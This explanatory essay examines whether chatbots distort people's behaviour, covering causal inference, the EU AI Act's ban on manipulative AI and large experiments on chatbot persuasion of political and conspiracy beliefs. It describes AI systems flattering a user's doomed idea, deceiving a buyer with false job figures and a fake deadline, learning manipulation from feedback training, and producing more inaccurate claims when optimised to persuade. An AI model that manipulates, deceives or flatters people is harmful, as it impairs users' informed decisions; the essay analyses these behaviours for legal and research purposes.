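# Do chatbots distort behaviour? The causal evidence, and the gap between changing minds and changing actions

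## From belief to harmful action: the links a causal claim must establish

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next words. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week for work, advice and company. Chatbots can change what people believe. Much of the public argument confuses this with a separate question, which is whether chatbots also impair people's judgement and so make them do things they would not otherwise have done, with harmful results. Legislators, judges, psychiatrists and experimental psychologists have each addressed part of that question, using different standards of proof.

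Marek, an invented example, is a warehouse supervisor with an idea for a cheap home battery. For six weeks he talks to a chatbot about it most nights, often until three in the morning. The chatbot encourages him from the start, and by the fifth week it calls the idea a breakthrough. In the seventh week Marek resigns, takes out a second mortgage and rents a workshop. The battery does not work, and within a year he has lost the house. His sister tells a reporter that the chatbot ruined him.

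She may be right. But her sentence contains five claims, and evidence for any one of them leaves the next one open.

| Link | The claim about Marek | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | He had these conversations, at this length, with these replies | Chat logs and account records |
| Belief or attitude | The conversations made him surer of the battery | His confidence, against what it would have been without them |
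| Behaviour | The conversations led him to resign and borrow | His actions, against what he would have done without them |
| Impaired decision-making | They did so by damaging his ability to make an informed choice | What the replies misstated or left out, and what he understood when he signed |
| Harm | He ended up worse off as a result | His money, health and family life, against how they would have gone otherwise |

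Intention, a person's stated plan, lies between belief and behaviour. If Marek told the chatbot in week five that he was going to quit his job, he was stating an intention, but many people who announce such plans are still in the same job a year later.

Most arguments skip the fourth link, from behavioural influence to behavioural distortion. Any change in what Marek did because of the conversations is behavioural influence, which can be healthy. Suppose the chatbot had told him accurately how often new hardware firms fail, and he had gone ahead knowing the risk. That would be influence with a bad outcome. It becomes distortion only if it worked by impairing his ability to make an informed decision, a distinction that European Union law also draws, in its own terms. Harm is a separate link, because Marek might have made a badly distorted decision and still become rich if the battery had worked.

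### Why one link does not prove the next

Medicine has long faced this problem. A trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure an earlier outcome, called a surrogate endpoint, and use it to infer the effect on survival. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, describes a case where this inference failed. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with poorer survival, and certain drugs prevented them, but patients who took those drugs died at a higher rate.

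A belief score after a chat is a surrogate endpoint for behaviour, and it can fail because the people whose minds change may not be the people who act. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, a chatbot convinces 50 who would never act on the belief. The other 50 would act on it if they held it, but the chatbot cannot change their minds. The chatbot therefore raises belief by 50 percentage points (pp). Making everyone believe would raise action by 50 pp, yet the chatbot has no effect on action.

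Now suppose ten of the doers start out as believers, and the chatbot talks them out of their belief. Belief still rises overall, from 10 people to 50, while action falls from 10 people to none. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes the general form, in which a treatment raises an intermediate measure, which raises the final outcome, yet the treatment lowers the final outcome. Knowing the direction of both links is therefore not enough to rule out the paradox. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) points out a similar gap within one person's history, where a cause of a cause of an event need not be a cause of that event.

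Behaviour can also change without a change in belief, and this matters just as much. Marek may have been sure of his battery for years but lacked a resignation letter and a completed loan application, both of which the chatbot drafted in a minute. Or he may have followed a suggestion because he wanted to keep a pleasant exchange going. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman built a theory of influence on such differences. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) distinguishes compliance, in which people go along outwardly, from identification, which rests on a relationship, and from internalization, in which the new view becomes part of what they believe and value. Ellenberg also describes a medical parallel, in which a drug protected patients with a rare immune disorder against serious infections without changing the laboratory markers that doctors had thought explained its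 benefit.

So a study that measures only beliefs can overstate an effect on action or miss one. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the action itself, which does not require knowing the mechanism. *Turtles all the way down* explains, for epidemiology, that on the counterfactual view of causation a difference in outcome between comparable groups is enough to establish an effect. A study could in principle show that exposure to a chatbot caused harm without examining the steps in between. It could not show that the chatbot caused the harm through "distortion", because that is a claim about those steps.

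### The comparison with what would have happened

Four of the five rows in the table depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the conversations. Y(1) is what Marek does if he has the conversations, and Y(0) is what he does if he doesn't. Each equals 1 if he borrows against the house and 0 if he does not. The effect of the conversations on Marek is Y(1) − Y(0). If he borrows either way, the effect is zero, however strongly the chatbot encouraged it.

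No one can ever calculate that difference for Marek. He had the conversations, so Y(0) never happened. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and described the statistical way round it: give up on the effect for one person and estimate the average over many. The average treatment effect is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over a population. Suppose 2,000 people with business ideas join a trial. A thousand of them, whom the researchers pick at random, discuss their idea with a chatbot for six weeks, and the other thousand use an ordinary search engine. Fifty people in the chatbot group then borrow against their homes, and 30 in the search group do. The estimated average treatment effect is 5% − 3% = 2 pp. One could also report, just as correctly, that the chatbot raised borrowing by two thirds.

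The search engine in that example matters because it is the alternative to which the chatbot is compared. Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, so "the effect of the chatbot" has no meaning until someone names the alternative. Without a chatbot, Marek might have spent his nights on an inventors' forum full of flatterers, or he might have slept. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) includes two alternatives in its definition of harm: a world without the AI companion, and a world in which the companion has a more responsible design. These can give different answers, because a chatbot might leave its users better off than no chatbot would but worse off than a more candid one would. The first comparison is needed to decide whether to ban a product, and the second to decide how to build it.

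### What random assignment does

The trial lets researchers estimate the outcomes they cannot observe because chance decided who got the chatbot. Let A be 1 for people in the chatbot group and 0 for people in the search group. Researchers observe the average outcome in the chatbot group, E[Y | A = 1]. For those people the observed outcome is Y(1), so this average equals E[Y(1) | A = 1]. Random assignment is unrelated to anyone's debts, sleep or temperament, so people in the chatbot group do not differ on average from the whole population in how they would respond, and E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)]. The same two steps show that the average outcome in the search group equals E[Y(0)], and subtracting this from the chatbot group's average gives the average effect.

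The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls randomly assigned groups exchangeable because, in a large enough trial, the result would have been the same if the research assistants had misread their instructions and treated the wrong group. Random assignment balances traits that nobody measured as well as those on the questionnaire. Later statistical adjustment cannot guarantee balance on the unmeasured traits.

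Random assignment identifies only the effects of what the researchers randomised. If a trial randomly assigns people to use a chatbot and records both their confidence and their borrowing, it gives a sound estimate of the chatbot's effect on each. It does not give the effect of confidence on borrowing, because the researchers did not randomise confidence. The participants who became convinced may have been more restless, and would have borrowed anyway. The treatment itself can also vary. *Causal Inference* warns that "a heart transplant" is not one treatment if surgeons differ in skill. Similarly, "a chatbot" covers different models, instructions and lengths of use, so a trial of ten minutes with one chatbot is weak evidence about the effects of six weeks with another.

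### When people choose for themselves

Outside trials, people decide for themselves how much to talk to a chatbot, and heavy users differ from light users. *Causal Inference* shows how such differences can mislead, using an invented population of 20 Greek gods, some of whom receive heart transplants. Of the 13 who receive one, 7 die (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who do not (43%), so the operation looks dangerous. But the book also lists whether each god would have died with a transplant and without one. Ten would have died if all had received transplants, and ten if none had, so the average effect is zero. This pattern would arise if the sicker gods received the transplants.

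Confounding occurs when a third factor drives both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose Marek's marriage ended that spring and he was sleeping four hours a night. Loneliness and insomnia could have led him to the chatbot and, separately, to a reckless decision. Researchers can adjust for such factors if they know about them and have data on them. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) notes that this always requires assumptions, which are generally impossible to test.

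In reverse causation, the outcome, or an early stage of it, produces the exposure. Marek may have all but decided to resign in week two and talked to the chatbot for hours each night as a result. In an interview with the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026), the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma compared the problem to a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, whose showers are a symptom of the mania rather than its cause. He also described an intermediate possibility, in which a person would have fallen ill anyway but heavy chatbot use makes the illness start sooner or become more severe. Dated chat logs are of limited help, because an illness can be under way before anyone, including the patient, notices it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that showing the exposure came first is necessary but not sufficient to establish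 causation.

We know about Marek because his sister called a reporter. People are unlikely to call one when a chatbot talks someone out of a second mortgage. This selective reporting shapes most of what the public knows about chatbot harms. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) gathered 71 news articles about 36 cases and cautioned that such reports may omit earlier illness, lost sleep and other strains. The collection also lacks a denominator, the total number of users from whom the cases came. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, cite more than 800 million weekly users for OpenAI's products. If some personal catastrophe struck one person in 100,000 each week for reasons unrelated to chatbots, about 8,000 of those users would suffer it every week, many of them with a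 recent chat on their phones. A list of cases can show that something deserves investigation, but not whether chatbots have made such cases more common.

### One person's act

Marek's sister wanted to know what happened to her brother, not what happens on average. Dawid and Musio distinguish between predicting what an intervention is likely to do (the effects of causes) and determining whether an earlier exposure caused something that has already happened to one person (the causes of effects). Her question is of the second kind. Lawyers similarly distinguish general causation, whether an exposure can produce a kind of harm at all, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular person. Dawid and Musio give the example of a woman who took the cholesterol drug Lipitor and developed diabetes. Although both facts are certain, a larger trial of Lipitor would not settle whether the drug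 caused her diabetes.

In the invented trial, 50 people in the chatbot group borrowed, compared with 30 in the search group. If the chatbot never dissuaded anyone from borrowing, 30 of the 50 would have borrowed anyway, and it made the difference for the other 20, or 40%. If it instead dissuaded 30 people who would have borrowed and persuaded 50 others to borrow, it made the difference for all 50. Both scenarios produce the same trial result, even with millions of participants. The probability that the chatbot caused a randomly chosen borrower in its group to borrow could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Dawid and Musio conclude that more facts about the person can narrow such a range but generally cannot reduce it to a single figure.

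An average effect of zero doesn't show how individuals were affected either. Among the 20 gods, the transplant killed six who would have lived without it and saved six who would have died, so the null average doesn't prove that the operation killed no one.

In a single case, investigators mostly have the record and the person's own account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, attributed an action to the AI's replies only if the user made the connection explicit. Under this rule, a user's report that they sent an email the chatbot wrote and it backfired would count, but a mention of a terrible decision last week would not. The rule filters out guesswork, but Marek could sincerely say that he followed the chatbot's advice even if he had been about to do the same thing anyway. Human acts also rarely have only one cause. The glossary of *AI-Generated Disinformation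 in the UK* (2026) allows for this by counting false information as a cause if the misunderstanding it produced was an essential factor in what followed, even if not the only one.

### Experiments that no one may run

A trial could settle the gravest questions by recruiting people at risk of psychosis or suicide, assigning half of them to a chatbot that endorses whatever they say, and comparing the number of psychotic episodes and suicides in each group. But Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to manipulate chatbot behaviour in an experiment to study delusions, and no review board would approve a trial that aimed at deaths. These outcomes are also rare. If an exposure tripled a risk from one in a million to three in a million, a trial would need a million people in each group to expect even two extra cases. Experimenters therefore study milder outcomes in willing adults, and evidence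 on the worst harms has to come from medical records, court files and chance events that exposed some people and not others.

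## The European Union's ban on AI that materially distorts behaviour

The European Union legislated without waiting for such evidence. Its AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's judgement and so cause them to do something they would not otherwise have done, with significant harm as the result. Those are the last three links in the chain that Marek's sister would have to prove. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

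Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its interpretation of the text. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) go through the article phrase by phrase, with examples, many of them about chatbots. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

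### The conditions

The European Commission lists four conditions, and the ban applies to a practice only if all four are met. The first is that someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the company that develops a chatbot and a shop that runs one on its website.

The system must also deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. The Act does not define manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission interprets manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free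 choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can qualify even if the person notices it but cannot resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do.

The third condition, the core of the ban, is that the technique must aim to distort people's behaviour "materially", or in fact do so. It must do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission reads "appreciably" as a substantial reduction in that ability, well beyond a minor influence. It considers a decision informed only if people understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour.

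Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, its duration, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies, while a bruise or temporary discomfort generally does not.

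Belief has no condition of its own. A false belief matters under Article 5(1)(a) only as a way of impairing a decision.

### One purchase, two conversations

Ilse, another invented example, is a 45-year-old hospital receptionist who has wondered about becoming a commercial drone pilot. A training school sells its €20,000 course through a chatbot on its website. Four in ten graduates find work as pilots within a year. After an hour with the chatbot, Ilse takes out a loan and enrols. Without the conversation, she would have closed the page. She never finds work as a pilot and spends eight years repaying the loan.

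In one version of the story, the chatbot honestly gives her the four-in-ten figure and the full cost of the loan, and mentions a cheaper evening course at another college. It then argues, reasonably, that her experience with shift work and anxious strangers would suit the job. In the other version, it falsely tells her that nine in ten graduates find work and that the last place will go at midnight. The school wrote both claims into the chatbot's instructions.

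| Condition | Accurate argument | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system in use | Met: the school uses the chatbot | Met |
| A prohibited technique | Not met: the chatbot argues openly from true information | Met: a false job figure and a false deadline |
| The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Not met: the school wants a sale, but seeks it by informing her | Met: the school meant the falsehoods to make her enrol |
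| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Not met: she knows the odds, the cost and an alternative | Met: she misjudges the odds and thinks she has no time to check |
| A decision she would not otherwise have taken | Met: without the chat she would have left | Met, if the comparison is again with no chat |
| Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Probably met: eight years of debt on a receptionist's pay | Probably met, for the same reason |
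| Outcome | Lawful persuasion | Probably banned |

The purchase, the debt and the conversation's effect on Ilse's behaviour are the same in both cases. A trial that recorded only enrolments and debts could find the same average treatment effect for both chatbots. To tell the chatbots apart, someone would have to look at what each one told her and what she understood when she signed.

The word "otherwise" is ambiguous in the deceptive version. The chatbot changed Ilse's decision compared with no conversation, but not compared with an honest chatbot, since the honest version shows that she would also have enrolled after a truthful pitch. The school could therefore argue that its lies made no difference. The European Commission's passage on deception allows both comparisons, because it refers to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the interaction, or without exposure to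 the deceptive content.

### How much causation an authority must show

An authority may not have to settle what Ilse herself would have done. The European Commission asks for a "plausible/reasonably likely causal link" between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and for a similar link between the behaviour and the harm. The effects need not have fully materialised if they are likely, or if the system is capable of producing them, judging by the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and any information about how the system affects people in real life. Product safety law works in the same way, since an inspector can take a dangerous kettle off the shelves before it injures anyone. A US court hearing a claim for damages over a death is instead dealing with harm that has already happened.

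The Commission borrows this standard from consumer law, in particular the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make transactions they would otherwise not have made. Under the Court of Justice's case law, an authority has to prove only that a practice was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it distorted anyone's behaviour. The average consumer is an imagined person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The test is not statistical, so an authority does not have to show that a given percentage of customers were affected. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

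The corresponding benchmark under the AI ban is the average individual in the group that the system targets. A reasonably careful person considering the drone course could well enrol because of a 90% job rate and a midnight deadline, so it would help the school little to argue that Ilse would have signed anyway. Consumer law also limits the defence that every statement was true. The Court has held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. The school's position would be weaker if the honest chatbot's four in ten had included graduates who flew one paid job and never worked again.

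The average-person standard fits chatbots poorly because they adapt their replies to each user. The Commission acknowledges this and allows authorities to take a specific individual's viewpoint when the manipulation is highly personalised. But authorities would then need to know how that person would have behaved without the manipulation, which nobody can observe.

Courts may reject this relaxed standard. In Article 5(1)(a), the words "reasonably likely" apply to the harm but not to the distortion. The clause on distortion refers to techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, "thereby causing" a different decision. A company could argue that an effect means something that has happened. It could add that the Commission wants the Article 5 bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. The Commission's best answer is that the Act complements consumer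 law, so courts should apply the two consistently.

The guidelines also mix causation with responsibility. When judging whether a causal link exists, the Commission considers whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. It excludes harm from external factors that the provider could neither foresee nor control, such as when a user becomes depressed because of events in their personal life. This exclusion partly addresses confounding, but whether a harm was foreseeable doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused it. An authority could therefore find no causal link under the guidelines even if the chatbot had contributed to the harm.

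### Harm that nobody intended

The article covers AI systems that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so an authority does not need to prove intent. The ban could still apply if the school had given its chatbot no false figures, but the chatbot had learned from past sales that invented deadlines make people sign. The European Commission notes that systems can learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to give the kinds of answers people rate highly.

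The Commission's main example is a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban applies, despite the provider's good intentions, if some users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice, do what they would not otherwise have done, and suffer a heart attack or similar harm. The Commission considers it enough that the chatbot is capable of distorting behaviour in a significantly harmful way and that the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent this. On this reading, an authority could act before any user was harmed.

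In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Its technique is more covert than the first chatbot's, so the difference in legal treatment comes from the harm.

Chatbots sometimes produce false statements that nobody designed or wanted, which engineers call hallucinations. The Commission says that a system which "incidentally presents false or misleading information" may not be using a deceptive technique. This is more likely if the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and if the system is not for sensitive settings such as health, education or elections. If Ilse's chatbot had made up the nine-in-ten figure by accident, the figure would have impaired her decision just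 as badly, but the school might have escaped the ban, although a chatbot that sells training is close to education.

Marek's case is harder to classify. His chatbot showed sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, when it called his poor idea a breakthrough. If it learned to do this because users rated praise highly, its behaviour fits the Commission's account of an unintended manipulative technique. The developer would reply that the flattery was incidental and that its engineers were working to reduce it. Whether the ban applied would probably depend on what the developer knew and how hard it had tried to fix the problem.

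### Vulnerable users

A companion ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It too requires that the system materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or an appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says impaired ability is not a separate requirement because these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to decide. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture.

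The categories are narrower than the ordinary meaning of "vulnerable". Extreme poverty counts, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it, so a chatbot that exploited an isolated adult outside these categories would be covered by the ban only if it fell under Article 5(1)(a). This matters for companion chatbots because many of their users are lonely.

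### The ban in December 2026

Authorities have had little time to use either provision. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, said that the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026, and that member states were still designating the responsible authorities. Most member states at a consultation meeting had seen no need to change the list of bans, partly because no one had enough practical experience to judge it. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). Accounts of how the conditions work are therefore based on the text, the guidelines and the comparison with consumer law.

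Lawmakers amended Article 5 in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Commission's current overview, *AI Act*, still lists manipulation and exploitation first among nine banned practices and refers readers to the 2025 guidelines. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that those guidelines do not cover the new bans. The Commission is consulting on separate draft guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

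### Should the ban protect belief?

Critics think the manipulation ban applies too late, because Article 5(1)(a) requires a bad result (outcome harm) as well as damage to a person's reasoning (process harm). Suppose a chatbot spends a month deceiving a man into believing that his brother stole from their mother. If the man tells nobody, behaves as he always has, and suffers no harm that an authority could identify, the ban does not apply.

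These critics appeal to the right to freedom of thought. Article 10 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees it, and the European Commission names it among the rights that the Article 5 bans aim to uphold. Where Charter rights correspond to those in the European Convention on Human Rights, they have the same meaning and scope. The Convention lets governments restrict the ways people manifest their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. The critics conclude that the Act has its priorities backwards, because it protects conduct but not the mind, which should have the stronger protection. One weakness of the argument is that human rights treaties mainly bind governments, and it is much less settled how far they oblige a government to protect people's thoughts from a company's chatbot.

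The gap is narrower than the critics' argument implies. The Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as impaired decision-making, and psychological harm counts as harm. If the man became severely distressed and broke with his family, the ban might apply. The ban is harder to apply to politics because, although a vote is behaviour, it is hard to say what significant harm voters suffer when a chatbot deceives them into choosing a different candidate. The Commission mentions broader societal harm mostly as something that can compound the harm to individuals.

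Defenders of the threshold reply that a lower one would catch ordinary persuasion. Advertisements, sermons and campaign leaflets try to change minds, but few set out every option with its risks and benefits, so most would fall short of the Commission's idea of an informed decision. If impairment alone could bring a fine of 7% of turnover, companies might stop their chatbots from arguing for anything, even for giving up smoking. The Charter also protects freedom of expression. Defenders can also point to laws that deal with lesser manipulation. Consumer law has no significant-harm threshold, and the EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive interface designs on online platforms.

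This defence works better for some conditions than for others. Ilse's honest chatbot escaped the ban because it used no prohibited technique, so lawmakers could remove the harm condition without banning honest argument. The harm condition is useful in doubtful cases. The Commission says that persuasion may appeal to emotion and that manipulation often exploits cognitive biases, and much advertising does both. Without a harm threshold, companies would face the Act's highest fines in cases where persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart. Consumer law does not close the gap critics identified, however, because it protects people as buyers. It would not cover the man whom the chatbot turned against his brother, because he bought nothing.

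The new ban on intimate images shows that EU lawmakers sometimes ban a use of AI without requiring proof of harm. The wording quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. It does not require distorted behaviour or significant harm. But an inspector can establish a breach by looking at the image and asking the person in it. A manipulated belief is much harder to detect. "Nine in ten graduates find work" may be a lie at one school and true at another, and even where it is a lie, an inspector could detect its effect on belief only by comparing people who heard it with similar people who did not.

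## Experiments in which chatbots changed political opinions and conspiracy beliefs

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign some people to hear a chatbot's argument, then compare their beliefs with those of people who didn't hear it. Most of this work builds on one study of conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed such a theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory with some participants, answering the evidence they had given, and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest.

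Belief in the first group fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. A drop of that size would take a person from 80 to 64, still more convinced than not. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Changing someone's belief with accurate information is not distortion, because a person who drops a false theory after hearing true evidence can then make a better-informed decision.

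Follow-up experiments reproduced the effect and also showed that chatbots can increase belief in conspiracies. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were writing to a human expert. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and a larger team told GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief roughly as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against the theory. It was much less effective at promoting conspiracies when told to use only accurate information. Both follow-ups share authors with the original study, so they are not fully independent checks on it.

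### Political issues and elections

The largest experiments concern politics. In December 2025 Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to persuade each participant of a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across all the versions tested, participants whom the models tried to persuade ended an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

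These figures are points on a rating scale, not percentages of people. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the others didn't move at all.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reported experiments around three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot was then randomly assigned to support one of the two.

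| Experiment | People compared | Groups compared | Gap in average rating, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK issues | 76,977 over three experiments | A persuasive chat and no persuasive chat | 9.4 |
| Lin and colleagues, US president, 2024 | 2,306 | A pro-Harris chatbot and a pro-Trump chatbot | 2.9 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canadian election, 2025 | 766 | A pro-Carney chatbot and a pro-Poilievre chatbot | 10.0 |
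| Lin and colleagues, Polish president, 2025 | 523 | A pro-Trzaskowski chatbot and a pro-Nawrocki chatbot | 9.9 |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts ballot measure | 193 people without strong views | A chatbot arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no" | 22.7 |

The first row is not comparable with the others. In the British experiments, the gap is between people whom a chatbot tried to persuade and people whom no chatbot tried to persuade. In the other experiments, it is between two groups whom chatbots tried to persuade in opposite directions. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each Canadian one moved people by about five points and each American one by about one and a half.

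Differences in how well people knew the subject may explain much of the spread in results. By the autumn of 2024, Americans had heard about Donald Trump for years, but few could have had a settled view on psychedelics. Earlier experiments cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that voters are easier to move with information about candidates they know less well. Even Massachusetts residents who strongly opposed the psychedelics measure moved nearly 15 points towards it, compared with similar people who had a control conversation. Their views on legalising cannabis, which the chatbot did not argue about, did not measurably change.

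### Dense factual claims

Each British participant's chatbot had one of eight randomly assigned instructions. One was to concentrate on facts and evidence, and a basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others used techniques from psychology, such as telling stories or recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values. The instruction to use facts moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing moved opinion less than the basic instruction did.

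Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims the model made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions, because the researchers randomised what they told the model, not how many claims it made, and a reply full of statistics may also differ in tone, length or apparent expertise. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the data were compatible with values from 0.09 to 0.99.

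The election experiments came closer to testing the effect of facts directly. Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots in Canada and Poland to persuade without using facts or evidence. This reduced the gap between the two groups from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Facts therefore accounted for most of the effect in both countries.

Two different processes could explain this result, and a rating of agreement can't distinguish between them. People may have learned something relevant and changed their minds, as one would hope. Or they may have given way because nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, and a long list of evidence looks like a strong case.

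The chatbots were less accurate when they made more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found 81% of all claims accurate, using an AI model with web search whose ratings they checked against those of professional fact-checkers. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for GPT-4.5, a larger model. The team also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the experiments made fewer than six, about one of them inaccurate.

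The falsehoods may not be what made the models persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. In the experiments' one direct test, a model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

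The election experiments support the same conclusion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in every country. Yet in Canada the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, shifted stated votes about as much as the one for Mark Carney, the Liberal.

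A voter who comes away from a chatbot believing seven false claims is worse informed on those seven points. But if only the true claims changed her mind, the chatbot misinformed her without the false claims affecting her opinion. To establish distortion, a researcher would have to vary the truth of the claims while holding their number constant, and then check what people understood afterwards.

### Why training mattered more than size or personal data

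Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, and the amount of computation this takes is a common measure of its size. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answers they want. Before these experiments, it was reasonable to fear that models would become more persuasive as they grew, or that a chatbot with personal information about each voter would find the arguments most likely to persuade that voter.

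Size helped, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equally large and differed in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in size. This shows that post-training can matter this much, but not which part of it made the difference, because OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed.

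The researchers therefore also did their own post-training. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, more persuasive by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models that their developers had already trained heavily. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations, without the selection step, had no reliable effect.

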